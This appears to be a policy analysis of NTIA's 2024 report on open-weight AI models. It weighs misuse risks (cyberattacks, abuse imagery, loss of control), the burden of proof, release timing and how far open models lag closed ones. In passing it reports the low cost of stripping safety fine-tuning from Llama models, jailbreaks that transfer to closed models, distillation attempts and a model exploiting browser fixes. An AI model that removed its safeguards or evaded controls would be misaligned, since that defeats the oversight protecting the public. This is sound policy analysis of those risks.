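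Any difference in risk between open and closed models would come largely from safeguards, which hardly matter until a model has enough knowledge to help someone cause harm, and then matter a great deal.

### Cyberattacks

NTIA judged that the marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It thought that in the near term open weights might help most with phishing and other forms of deception, rather than with breaking into systems directly.

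The evidence most specific to open weights was about the cost of removing safeguards, which matters for every kind of misuse, including weapons. In an endnote at the start of the chapter, NTIA cited a 2023 study in which researchers removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. That figure was soon out of date. *Badllama 3*, published the same month as NTIA's report in 2024, put the cost at under $2.50 for Llama 3 70B, a model with more than five times as many parameters.

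When removing a developer's built-in safeguards costs $2.50, they offer almost no protection against anyone determined to remove them. But removing them does not make the model more capable, so a model that is bad at hacking will still be bad at it once it stops refusing. The cost of removing safeguards therefore has to be considered alongside evidence about what the model can do.

People can also defeat the safeguards on closed models. NTIA cited research in which outsiders removed GPT-4's protections through fine-tuning. It also noted that a method for breaking Llama 2's safeguards worked on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. People can experiment on an open model without the developer seeing them, and some of the weaknesses they find also affect closed models.

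NTIA did not pursue a problem this creates for measuring marginal risk. If releasing an open model helps people break into closed ones, the release makes the closed models more dangerous too. Subtracting the risk of closed models from the risk of open ones then leaves out part of the harm the release caused.

For evidence of actual crime, NTIA relied on an account from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which the news site ZDNet reported in February 2024. In the main text NTIA wrote that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details, but in an endnote it wrote that the model "has already helped" them. Even if the endnote is right, it shows only that criminals used an open model. Showing marginal risk would require evidence that the attackers did more with Llama 2 than they could have done with a closed model or with the hacking tools already free online, and NTIA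 cited none.

In the most impressive demonstrations the report cited, closed models hacked websites without human help. These demonstrations were evidence about AI in general, but they could also serve as a warning about later open models, since NTIA expected open models to gain similar abilities within months or years.

NTIA gave several reasons to expect little change from open weights. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and criminals might not bother to replace methods that already worked. Defenders can also use open models to analyse confidential security data and look for flaws in their own software. NTIA did not estimate whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

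### The rise in attacks in 2026

Attackers have since made much more use of AI. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

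NTIA had quoted the same agency's January 2024 forecast, in which the centre expected any near-term help from AI in finding and exploiting software flaws to go mainly to attackers who were already capable. The centre also saw a realistic possibility that limits on expertise, time and money would matter less as better models spread. The cheaper attacks of 2026 fit that possibility, while the lack of new methods is consistent with NTIA's view that AI might continue existing trends in cybercrime instead of transforming it.

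The rise is strong evidence that AI in general now adds to the risk of cyberattacks. It is harder to determine how much open weights add, because the attackers also had resold access to models, presumably closed ones, since anyone can download an open model. The added risk from open weights depends on how many of the attacks would have happened if the open models had not existed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks rise by 100 a month, with attackers using open models in 60 of them and resold access in the other 40. If 45 of the 60 would have gone ahead with resold access instead, open weights added only 15 attacks. If resold access is too expensive or unreliable for most of these attackers, the number is closer to 60. Counting which model each attacker used would help, but it would not show how many of the 60 attacks would have happened without open models.

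The answer could also change over time. A company that discovers resold accounts can close them, and some of the people who lose access will turn to open models. Open models would then be used in a larger share of the remaining attacks, even if the models had not improved. A restriction on new releases would help only if newer models made the attacks substantially worse.

NTIA's verdict of "unclear" on cyberattacks has held up better than its verdict on weapons, although the harm from AI as a whole is much easier to see than it was in 2024.

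### Loss of control

Biden's order also listed models that evade human control as an example of danger. NTIA dealt with this in a single endnote. It called the risk speculative and said that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It quoted the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which described agents that did well in the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use. NTIA said it therefore could not yet discuss the risk in any depth.

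That reason no longer applies, because by late 2026 AI agents were completing long, complicated software projects with little supervision. The question NTIA postponed therefore needs an answer now, although the agents' competence alone does not show that open weights add to the risk of losing control of AI.

NTIA had already noted that open weights might matter here because users can remove a model's safeguards and can also run it with more permissions, or in other settings, than its developer intended.

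### Sexual abuse imagery

The report's chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being* covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, which is sexual imagery of people made or shared without their consent. This was the hard case for NTIA's advice against restrictions. People were already using open models to make both kinds of material, so NTIA did not have to rely on forecasts or on experiments in which researchers played roles.

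NTIA first compared open models with older technology. Before image generators, making a realistic fake took a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. Artificial child abuse imagery mostly looked like drawings. With open models, people could make realistic sexual images of real people at little or no cost, even those who had never shared a nude picture. NTIA cited a survey of deepfake pornography in which 99% of the people targeted were women.

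NTIA pointed out that a company running its own closed model can more easily block requests for such imagery. This protection is imperfect. In one of the best-known incidents, people used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. In the web version of the chapter, NTIA added, without giving a source, that open models generate most of this content.

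NTIA concluded that open models had increased marginal risk over both closed models and existing technologies because of the "sheer volume and speed of production they enable". Mouton and colleagues had tested for a different effect, an improvement in the quality of a plan. With abuse imagery, much of the damage comes from how many people can make the material and how much of it they make. Enough of it can overwhelm the staff of online platforms and the police. Their systems were already under strain before image generators became common. According to an article that NTIA cited, technology companies reported more than 45 million photos and videos of child sexual abuse in 2018.

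The evidence for this finding is better than for the other two, but it has gaps. Researchers had documented large increases in AI-made abuse imagery since open models appeared, but those increases do not show how much of the material people would otherwise have made with closed models. NTIA gave no breakdown by type of model and admitted that the added risk was hard to estimate precisely. It cited Kapoor and colleagues for the finding of marginal risk. Their assessment concerned intimate imagery of real people, and NTIA applied the conclusion to child abuse material as well. That was an inference, though a reasonable one, since the same lack of control over open models affects both.

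NTIA was less decisive about political deepfakes (fake recordings or videos of politicians). It wrote that open models had introduced marginal risk to elections, but also that they might not make the problem substantially worse, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models. In January 2024, someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate Biden in calls that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting. NTIA also reported that researchers disagreed about whether making written disinformation cheaper to produce mattered much when the hard part was getting people to see it.

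Closed alternatives existed for sexual images too, so they cannot fully explain why NTIA reached a firmer conclusion about those images. A likely reason is that closed models' safeguards make more difference for them. A company can refuse nearly all requests for sexual images of real people, but it could not easily refuse every request for a picture or recording of a politician without also blocking satire and ordinary campaigning.

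Although NTIA found marginal risk for sexual abuse imagery, the restrictions Biden had asked about would have done little to reduce it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 860 million parameters, far below the order's size threshold, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion that NTIA mentioned had only 3 billion. NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion, so a rule using the order's definition would have covered none of them.

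Lowering the size threshold would not have solved the problem, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already public. Researchers had found child sexual abuse material in its training data, which developers can now screen out only for later models. Abuse imagery was NTIA's clearest evidence of harm from open weights. In weighing restrictions, NTIA cited it as an example of a serious harm that a poorly designed restriction could miss, which made it part of the case against restricting weights by size.

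Restricting future image generators of any size could still have had some value. NTIA expected the threat to grow as open models became more advanced, and a restriction could have prevented the growth that came from new abilities. But people could still have made the same kinds of images with the models they already had. To address those images, NTIA looked to measures such as better moderation on online platforms and support for victims.

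This finding has aged better than the one on weapons because it does not depend on what the newest models can do.

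## Why thin evidence led to no restrictions

NTIA had found that open weights clearly added to the harm from sexual abuse imagery, that their effect on cyberattacks was unclear, and that no model helped anyone make weapons. Those findings do not lead to a recommendation on their own, because NTIA thought models were changing too fast to say whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed their marginal benefits. It also could not resolve narrower trade-offs, such as whether the benefits of open weights for safety research outweigh the new risks of misuse. Since it still advised against restrictions, its case must rest on something other than a comparison of risks and benefits.

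### The three courses and their pros and cons

NTIA compared three courses the government could take. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists these pros and cons:

| Course | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Criminals and hostile states find it harder to adapt models for harm. Limits on models trained on biological data might raise the barrier to biological weapons. Rival states lose a base for their own research. | Outsiders can examine fewer models. Research slows, including research on safety. Investment and talent may move abroad. A badly drawn rule misses some harms, such as abuse imagery from small models. The risks persist if other countries do not restrict. |
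| Monitor, and build the capacity to respond | The government gains time to hire staff and build expertise. It can aim its measures at specific risks. The country keeps the benefits of open models in the meantime. | Rival states can still build on US models. Monitoring costs the government money and burdens companies, especially small ones. Compulsory disclosure may expose trade secrets. Done badly, it uses up money without reducing risk. |
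| Accept or promote openness | Developers face the least regulation. Innovation and research benefit, small businesses get access, and academics may regain ground they have lost to companies. | The government learns less about the risks and prepares no response. Promotion may make the risks worse. Anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use a model that creates a new biological or cyber threat. |

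NTIA plays down the most serious drawback of monitoring, which is that a developer may release a harmful model while officials are still collecting evidence. Its list of drawbacks refers back to the risks of not restricting weights in half a sentence, and most of the rest covers costs to the government and to companies.

The first row covers a wide range of policies, from a complete ban on publishing weights to a mandatory staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for problems before going further. NTIA acknowledged that targeted restrictions may have fewer drawbacks than broad ones, but it did not list separate pros and cons for a narrow rule, such as a short compulsory test for the few most capable models. A narrow rule like that would avoid many of the drawbacks in the table, so the case against restrictions as a group doesn't show that such a rule would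 have been a bad idea.

### The argument step by step

NTIA did not set out its reasoning as a single argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. Nobody can yet weigh the marginal risks of open weights against their marginal benefits.
2. Restrictions have known costs to research, competition and safety work.
3. A ban on release would also cut off evidence that the government needs in order to weigh the risks.
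4. US restrictions achieve little if other countries release similar models.
5. Monitoring keeps the option to restrict later.

Therefore the government should monitor open models and not restrict them for now.

Uncertainty about the balance of risks and benefits doesn't favour either side. Restrictions are less attractive because they would hinder research and reduce the evidence available, and because other countries release models too. Going without restrictions seems safe because they can be imposed later. If that option is worth little, the argument is much weaker, because deciding not to restrict a model now could mean never restricting it.

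The downsides of restrictions were easier to document than the risks of release, since people were already using open models for research. NTIA listed work on software vulnerabilities, watermark failures, and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Llama 2 had helped outsiders study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method introduced by OpenAI, a closed developer. NTIA also considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing by outside auditors. It quoted a comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which said that researchers had used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

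But Mistral 7B has about 7 billion parameters, so a restriction based on Biden's definition would not have applied to it. Research on small models would have continued under a restriction on large ones, as would abuse imagery, so the loss of that research can't count as a drawback of the restriction.

NTIA was more cautious about the benefits to competition. Advanced models are expensive to train and cheap to copy, and a few companies tend to dominate markets of that kind. Open weights let a start-up build a product without training its own model or depending on a competitor's API. But NTIA doubted that they would much affect competition among the companies that train the most advanced models, because computing power is so unevenly distributed. Meta expected to have 350,000 of one leading type of AI chip by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. For similar reasons, NTIA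 said the net benefit to AI research might be limited. The evidence on benefits was therefore thin too, but NTIA called for "significant evidence" only about risks.

The benefits of open weights have probably grown since 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla advocates for open source, but the small gap and lower price are good reasons to expect that a ban would hurt users more now than it would have in 2024. The small gap also makes it more likely that any dangerous ability of the leading closed models will soon appear in an open model, which nobody can withdraw.

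### Where the burden of proof falls

When the evidence is insufficient either way, the outcome depends on the default, and NTIA's default was to allow release. NTIA wrote that restrictions on access would substantially burden open-model developers and users and "should require significant evidence of risk". It did not ask developers for significant evidence of safety before publishing weights.

Reasonable arguments support putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. NTIA said its advice followed longstanding US policies that support wide access to digital technologies, and governments normally have to justify stopping people from publishing things. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. By contrast, a drug company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, even though it can recall a harmful drug and no one can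 recall model weights. But most models are harmless, and a general-purpose technology has so many uses that no developer could prove all of them safe in advance.

NTIA's test for intervening sets a higher bar than a simple default against restrictions. NTIA said the government should consider intervening once the indicators crossed their thresholds "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's marginal benefits are worth 10 units and that "substantially" means twice as much. If the model's expected harm is 15 units, releasing it leaves the public 5 units worse off, but the government still has no reason to intervene under this test.

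NTIA used a looser phrase when it introduced its recommendation, keeping open the option to restrict if the risks "sufficiently outweigh" the benefits. Risks that exceeded the benefits by 1 unit could meet that test if the harm were permanent and the restriction had few downsides. NTIA did not explain the difference between the phrases, and it may not have intended one. Still, the stricter phrase appears in the part about taking action, where an official applying the advice would look.

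A safety margin like this makes sense when estimates are poor, because an agency that acted whenever risk slightly exceeded benefit would often restrict harmless models by mistake. But the margin also makes the government more likely to let a dangerous model through, and unlike a mistaken restriction, a release cannot be undone.

### What people can learn without releasing a model

NTIA wrote that prohibiting releases would limit "crucial evidence-gathering", which is true of some kinds of evidence. A laboratory test can't reveal how many criminals will adopt a model or what outsiders will build from it. Harm can depend on how many people use a model, as in NTIA's example of deepfakes, which are a bigger problem when high school students everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates than when only a foreign agent can make them.

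Other evidence doesn't depend on public release. Testers need good access to a model to find out whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen or find flaws in software, but a developer can give them that access privately. NTIA itself recommended several such methods, including audits of closed models and structured access for researchers. It also proposed that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights became public. However, publishing a bad test result does not by itself stop a release. And a ban on new releases would have left researchers with the open models they already had.

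A staged release can also supply some evidence about real use. In a comment that NTIA cited, Anthony Barrett said developers should hold back the weights until a more controlled release had run for long enough without substantial risks or harms emerging. The developer would see how people used the model while it could still be withdrawn, but would not see what they could do without the safeguards unless it had also asked testers to remove them.

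NTIA acknowledged a different weakness in the claim that monitoring keeps the option to restrict. Without better research and monitoring, it wrote, evidence that would justify restrictions "might arise only after" developers had released the models concerned. The government could still restrict later models, but it would be too late to restrict the model that had supplied the evidence.

Evidence arrived late in at least one case in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to August. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a report on 29 October showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By then the weights had been public for about two months or more.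 The evidence came late because the test was run after the release. The test does not seem to have required public weights, so testers with private access to the model could presumably have run it before August.

NTIA's two claims about evidence are therefore in tension. It treated release as essential for learning when it argued against restrictions, but its case for monitoring works only if testers can learn much about the dangers beforehand, from closed models and private access. If they can, delaying an open release sacrifices little knowledge. If they can learn only from the release itself, warnings from monitoring will come too late.

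These claims can be partly reconciled, because private tests show what a model can do, while public use shows what people do with it. This offers some reassurance about harms that build up gradually and visibly, as abuse imagery did, but very little about one that could happen suddenly, such as a biological attack. NTIA also hoped that dangerous capabilities would appear in closed models first, giving warning before open models caught up. Its case therefore depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up.

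### A toy example of the value of waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses economic theory to model this problem. In the model, people can learn about a technology either by developing it further or by waiting. Developing it is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays benefits that people are impatient to have. Restraint today has option value because people can still stop if they learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous.

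This toy example, with invented numbers, applies the idea to a single open-weight model. The model would be useful for a year and bring 10 units of benefit. It has a probability p of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause 200 units of harm. Nobody can undo a release. The government can allow release now, ban it permanently, or delay it by half a year, which would lose half the benefit.

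- **Release now:** 10 − 200p. The benefits arrive either way, and the harm arrives with probability p.
- **Permanent ban:** 0.
- **Delay with a perfect test:** 5(1 − p). If the model is safe, the developer releases it after six months and people get the remaining 5 units. If it is dangerous, the test shows this and the developer never releases it.
- **Delay in which nobody learns anything:** 5 − 200p. The developer releases the model after six months whether or not it is dangerous.

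Delay with a perfect test beats immediate release when:

5(1 − p) > 10 − 200p, so 195p > 5, so p > about 2.6%

Immediate release beats a permanent ban as long as p is below 5%. The table gives the results for a few values of p.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Delay with a perfect test | Delay with nothing learned | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 4.95 | 3 | 0 |
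| 2% | 6 | 4.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 4.85 | −1 | 0 |
| 4% | 2 | 4.80 | −3 | 0 |
| 6% | −2 | 4.70 | −7 | 0 |

If nothing can be learned without release, delay is 5 units worse than releasing now, whatever p is. Someone who believes this has no reason to wait and should either release the model or ban it. Someone who believes testers can find the danger in six months should want a delay even when p is 3%, where release is still clearly better than a ban. The two can agree on how dangerous the model is and still disagree about policy, because they disagree about what people can learn before release.

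Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a test catches a fraction d of them and never raises a false alarm, delay beats immediate release when p × d exceeds about 2.6%. If the test catches half of them, delay beats immediate release only when p is above 5.1%, and by then a permanent ban is better than either. With these numbers, delay can be the best choice only if the test catches more than about 51% of dangerous models. If a perfect test took one month instead of six, delay would give up only a twelfth of the benefits and would be the best choice whenever p was above about 0.4%.

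The example also shows a flaw in any test based only on whether risks outweigh benefits. At p = 3%, the expected harm is 6 units and the benefit is 10, so the benefits outweigh the risks, but delaying release for a perfect test is still better than releasing the model immediately. NTIA's test compares releasing the model with not having it, and leaves out the option of releasing it later, after someone has checked it. If "substantially outweigh" means twice as much, the government would not consider acting until p reached 10%, where release has an expected result of −10 units.

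Thin evidence about p doesn't favour release either. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 7% should treat it as 3.5% in this example, which is above the point where a good test is worth the wait. Uncertainty can even be a reason to delay, if the delay would reduce it.

NTIA might answer that p was far below 2.6% for the models of July 2024, and it would probably be right. *Technology Speed Limits* discusses a 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The paper concludes that a pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. This supports learning by doing, though it concerns AI development in general, not the release of weights. It is also weaker evidence about later models, because a model that can turn a security fix into an attack may be dangerous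 even though less capable ones were harmless.

### If other countries release similar models anyway

NTIA wrote that if other countries able to develop these models did not restrict them as well, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". Even a perfect test of American models before release would do little good if attackers could download an equally capable foreign model.

In 2024 this claim was hard to reconcile with another part of NTIA's report. NTIA said that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations, including "countries of concern", its term for rival states. It feared that those states would build on the American models and use them for military and intelligence work, and that this would undercut US controls on chip exports. The controls are meant to make it hard for rivals to train advanced models, but a rival that can download a finished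 model needs fewer chips.

If rivals depended on American models, restricting those models would have held them back. If they could build equally good ones themselves, a restriction would have achieved little, but there would also have been less to fear from their copying. NTIA could reasonably give some weight to both the fear of copying and the claim that restrictions would be futile, since countries' abilities varied and were changing, but it could not give both full weight. In 2024 the American lead made the fear of copying fairly plausible, while the claim of futility was more of a forecast.

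The forecast has come true. In Lambert's timeline of 18 key open-weight releases, Chinese companies made none of the releases in 2023, two of the four in 2024, five of the six in 2025, and all four in 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it about three months behind. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

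A state whose own developers publish the best open models has little reason to build on inferior American ones, so the fear of copying is now much weaker for models like Ergo. It would still apply if an American company released the weights of a model like Claude Fable 5.2, which is well ahead of anything people can now download. Rivals can also learn from American models that stay closed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic had described industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models, which means sending them huge numbers of requests and training another model on the answers. Keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, although a company can watch for it and block some of it.

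Some US companies now rely on Chinese models, which partly reverses the dependence that NTIA worried about. Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for its customer service agent, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose such use on their websites, to discourage them from relying on Chinese models without imposing new restrictions. The embarrassment of disclosure might deter Airbnb, but it would not deter a criminal who wants to use the same model.

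The case for a US restriction is weaker than it was in 2024 for any model that is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on releasing Ergo would have left a more capable model available to everyone. Restricting a model well ahead of the Chinese ones could still delay open access to that level of capability. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model first reached the same level, so the delay might be only about two months. That could be enough time to fix vulnerable software, but it's a short time to prepare for biological threats. Foreign developers might take longer to match a specialised model, such as a biological design tool trained on confidential data.

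Foreign release also reduces the benefits lost by restricting an American model. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a foreign developer will release an equivalent of the model in the toy example, whatever the US does. The American release then makes a difference only in the other 20% of cases, so its expected harm falls from 200p to 40p and its expected benefit falls from 10 units to 2. The expected net benefit is 2 − 40p, and the break-even point is still 5%. If foreign models are good substitutes for both attackers and ordinary users, they make the American decision less important without changing which decision is right.

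Some of the benefits, mostly national ones, don't transfer so easily. NTIA thought that wide use of American open models would help the US set global norms for AI, strengthen its alliances and lead developing countries to rely less on models from rival states. These are reasons for the US to release models even when equally good foreign ones exist, but they concern American influence and have little to do with how dangerous the models are.

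The claim that others will release anyway also depends on decisions that could change. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, gives a commercial reason for Moonshot's openness. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, spreading it much further than Moonshot could alone. If that is the main motive, American restrictions would not weaken it. But a company with plenty of chips might prefer to keep its best model private and charge for it, as most leading American developers do.

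If every country decides that restraint is pointless because the others won't show any, they may all release models that each would rather had stayed closed. NTIA's point is therefore an argument only against acting alone. NTIA recognised this when it said that the effectiveness of restrictions depends in significant part on international alignment, and it told the government to prioritise international collaboration.

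Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US is more likely to get such an agreement if it has leading open models of its own, because the two governments' commitments would then be comparable and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to weaken its industry. Hedlin also thinks that a US ban would make the world less safe by leaving Chinese models without open American competitors, and wants the government to pay developers to produce safer American ones. The argument about negotiation is plausible, but the one about safety is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the most capable model with the weakest protections.

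## The gap between closed and open models as an early warning

NTIA hoped to find evidence of a danger in closed models before open-weight models that posed the same danger were released. In 2024 the strongest models were closed, and open-weight models tended to reach the same abilities later. If a closed model turned out to be good at finding flaws in software, officials could expect open-weight models to become good at it too, and could use the time in between to prepare.

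NTIA called this kind of measurement a leading indicator, meaning a sign of risks, benefits or abilities that open-weight models do not have yet but will. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between an ability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight models. A government that wants to restrict open weights has to act within that time, because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

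### What the forecast requires

Getting an early warning from closed models requires testing them. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of these models, by officials or by independent bodies, and to require audits "where appropriate and where authority exists". It cared most about closed models more capable than the best open-weight ones, since only those give warning. It also wanted independent researchers to have access, and noted that the US AI Safety Institute planned to test leading models before and after deployment. Where no law requires an audit, the early warning depends on companies agreeing to give testers access.

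NTIA proposed comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time, so that officials could see when an open-weight model was about to match or overtake a closed one. A single round of tests wouldn't show how quickly the gap was closing. The tasks have to be hard, because once both kinds of model get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to show which is more capable. NTIA also wanted officials to track the models' persistent limitations and any available information about their training data. For instance, others might take longer to reproduce an ability that a company got from confidential data.

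The time officials have to act also depends on when the testing starts:

time left to act = days of early access + gap − days of testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers get a closed model 30 days before its release and need 45 days to find a dangerous ability, and that an equivalent open-weight model is released 120 days after the closed one. Officials then have 30 + 120 − 45 = 105 days of warning before the open model is released. If the testers have to wait for the closed model's public release, officials have 75 days. If nobody thinks to test for that ability until two months after that release, officials have 15 days.

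### Estimates from 2024

In its request for comment, NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, which makes AI models for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, gave eight to ten months for particular models. Meta and EleutherAI said that no general estimate was possible. The answer does vary a great deal with the abilities and models being compared, though an agreed number would also have made it easier to set a timetable for regulating their open-weight models.

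Llama 3.1 405B, released a week before NTIA's report, undercut all of these estimates. Raschka later calculated that it was only 71 days behind the closed models. This is a single model on general benchmarks, so it does not show that the commenters were wrong about other abilities. But by his calculation, a closed model of the same level came out in mid-May, after NTIA's comment deadline, so both that model and its open equivalent appeared during the inquiry.

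### Measurements from 2026

The most detailed recent measurement of the gap covers cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published it in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

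AISI also let the models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and a model can stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

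Other cyber measurements fall in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A Lyptus Research study compared models by how long the hacking tasks they could handle would take a person, and put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. The study also found that the length of tasks the leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the closed models could manage tasks about twice as long as the open ones.

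The gap looks shorter on general ability. Raschka compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference comes from which ability the researchers tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models overall, but officials can learn little about hacking ability from that ranking. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind. Even within cybersecurity, the result depends on the test. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real security problems, but did worse than Western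 models on other security and coding benchmarks. The gap on CyberGym was therefore zero or less, while Epoch's index showed a gap of six months or more.

The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days, when its weights came out on 4 November, to 93 by 3 December only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The measured gap is therefore near its shortest on release day and near its longest just before the next release.

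Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its general index and counted back to the last time the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one, not just close enough that chance could explain the difference. An official worried about missing a danger would prefer the four-month figure, since a model that is roughly as good may be good enough for an attacker.

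Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests or fail to keep the questions out of the training data. Poor hosting could account for part of the difference, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run open models badly. But Epoch AI also warns that its public benchmarks may understate the gap.

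It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on other researchers' data, also says the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The LessWrong post finds the opposite, with the gap smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and growing since then. Epoch AI's average gap was three months between 2023 and October 2025 and rose slightly to four in 2026. Raschka's figures show no clear trend, with DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

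Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that measuring all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because every benchmark is a product of its time. This makes NTIA's plan harder to carry out than it sounds, since tasks kept for years become too easy and replacing them prevents comparison with older results. AISI got around this by using only the 70 of its 96 narrow tasks that allowed a historical comparison. It then checked the full set with a larger computing budget, and the matches between models did not change.

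### Past gaps and future ones

All of these measurements show how long ago a closed model was as good as a given open-weight model. A policymaker wants to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it has happened. If closed models improve in sudden jumps, the last gap may be a poor guide to the next. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

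Estimates of the gap for Mythos Preview differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, and said that GLM-5.3 was now similarly capable. GLM-5.3 came out in August, which would make the gap about four months.

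Barry's figure of six to seven months is less clear on this point because it depends on the starting date. If it is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model is no better than closed models from January or February, which preceded Mythos Preview. If it is counted back from October, when the figure came out, the comparison is with closed models from March or April, close to the date of Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes separate tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

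GLM-5.3 can build whole attacks unaided, so it probably had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, though it did not match it in every respect. For a warning system, the kind of ability matters more. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has a commercial interest in stressing its dangers, but Irregular's results also show that the ability is real.

### Whether officials could act in time

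NTIA published its report 160 days, a little over five months, after its request for comment. The report was only advice, and a binding rule takes longer. Under the procedures of 2024, an agency writing an ordinary federal regulation normally gave the public 60 days to comment, and a major rule had to wait another 60 days after publication before it took effect. Between those two periods, the agency had to read the comments and finish the text, and the equivalent work on NTIA's report took 125 days. At that speed a rule would take 60 + 125 + 60 = 245 days, or about eight months, even if the agency had a draft ready on the first day.

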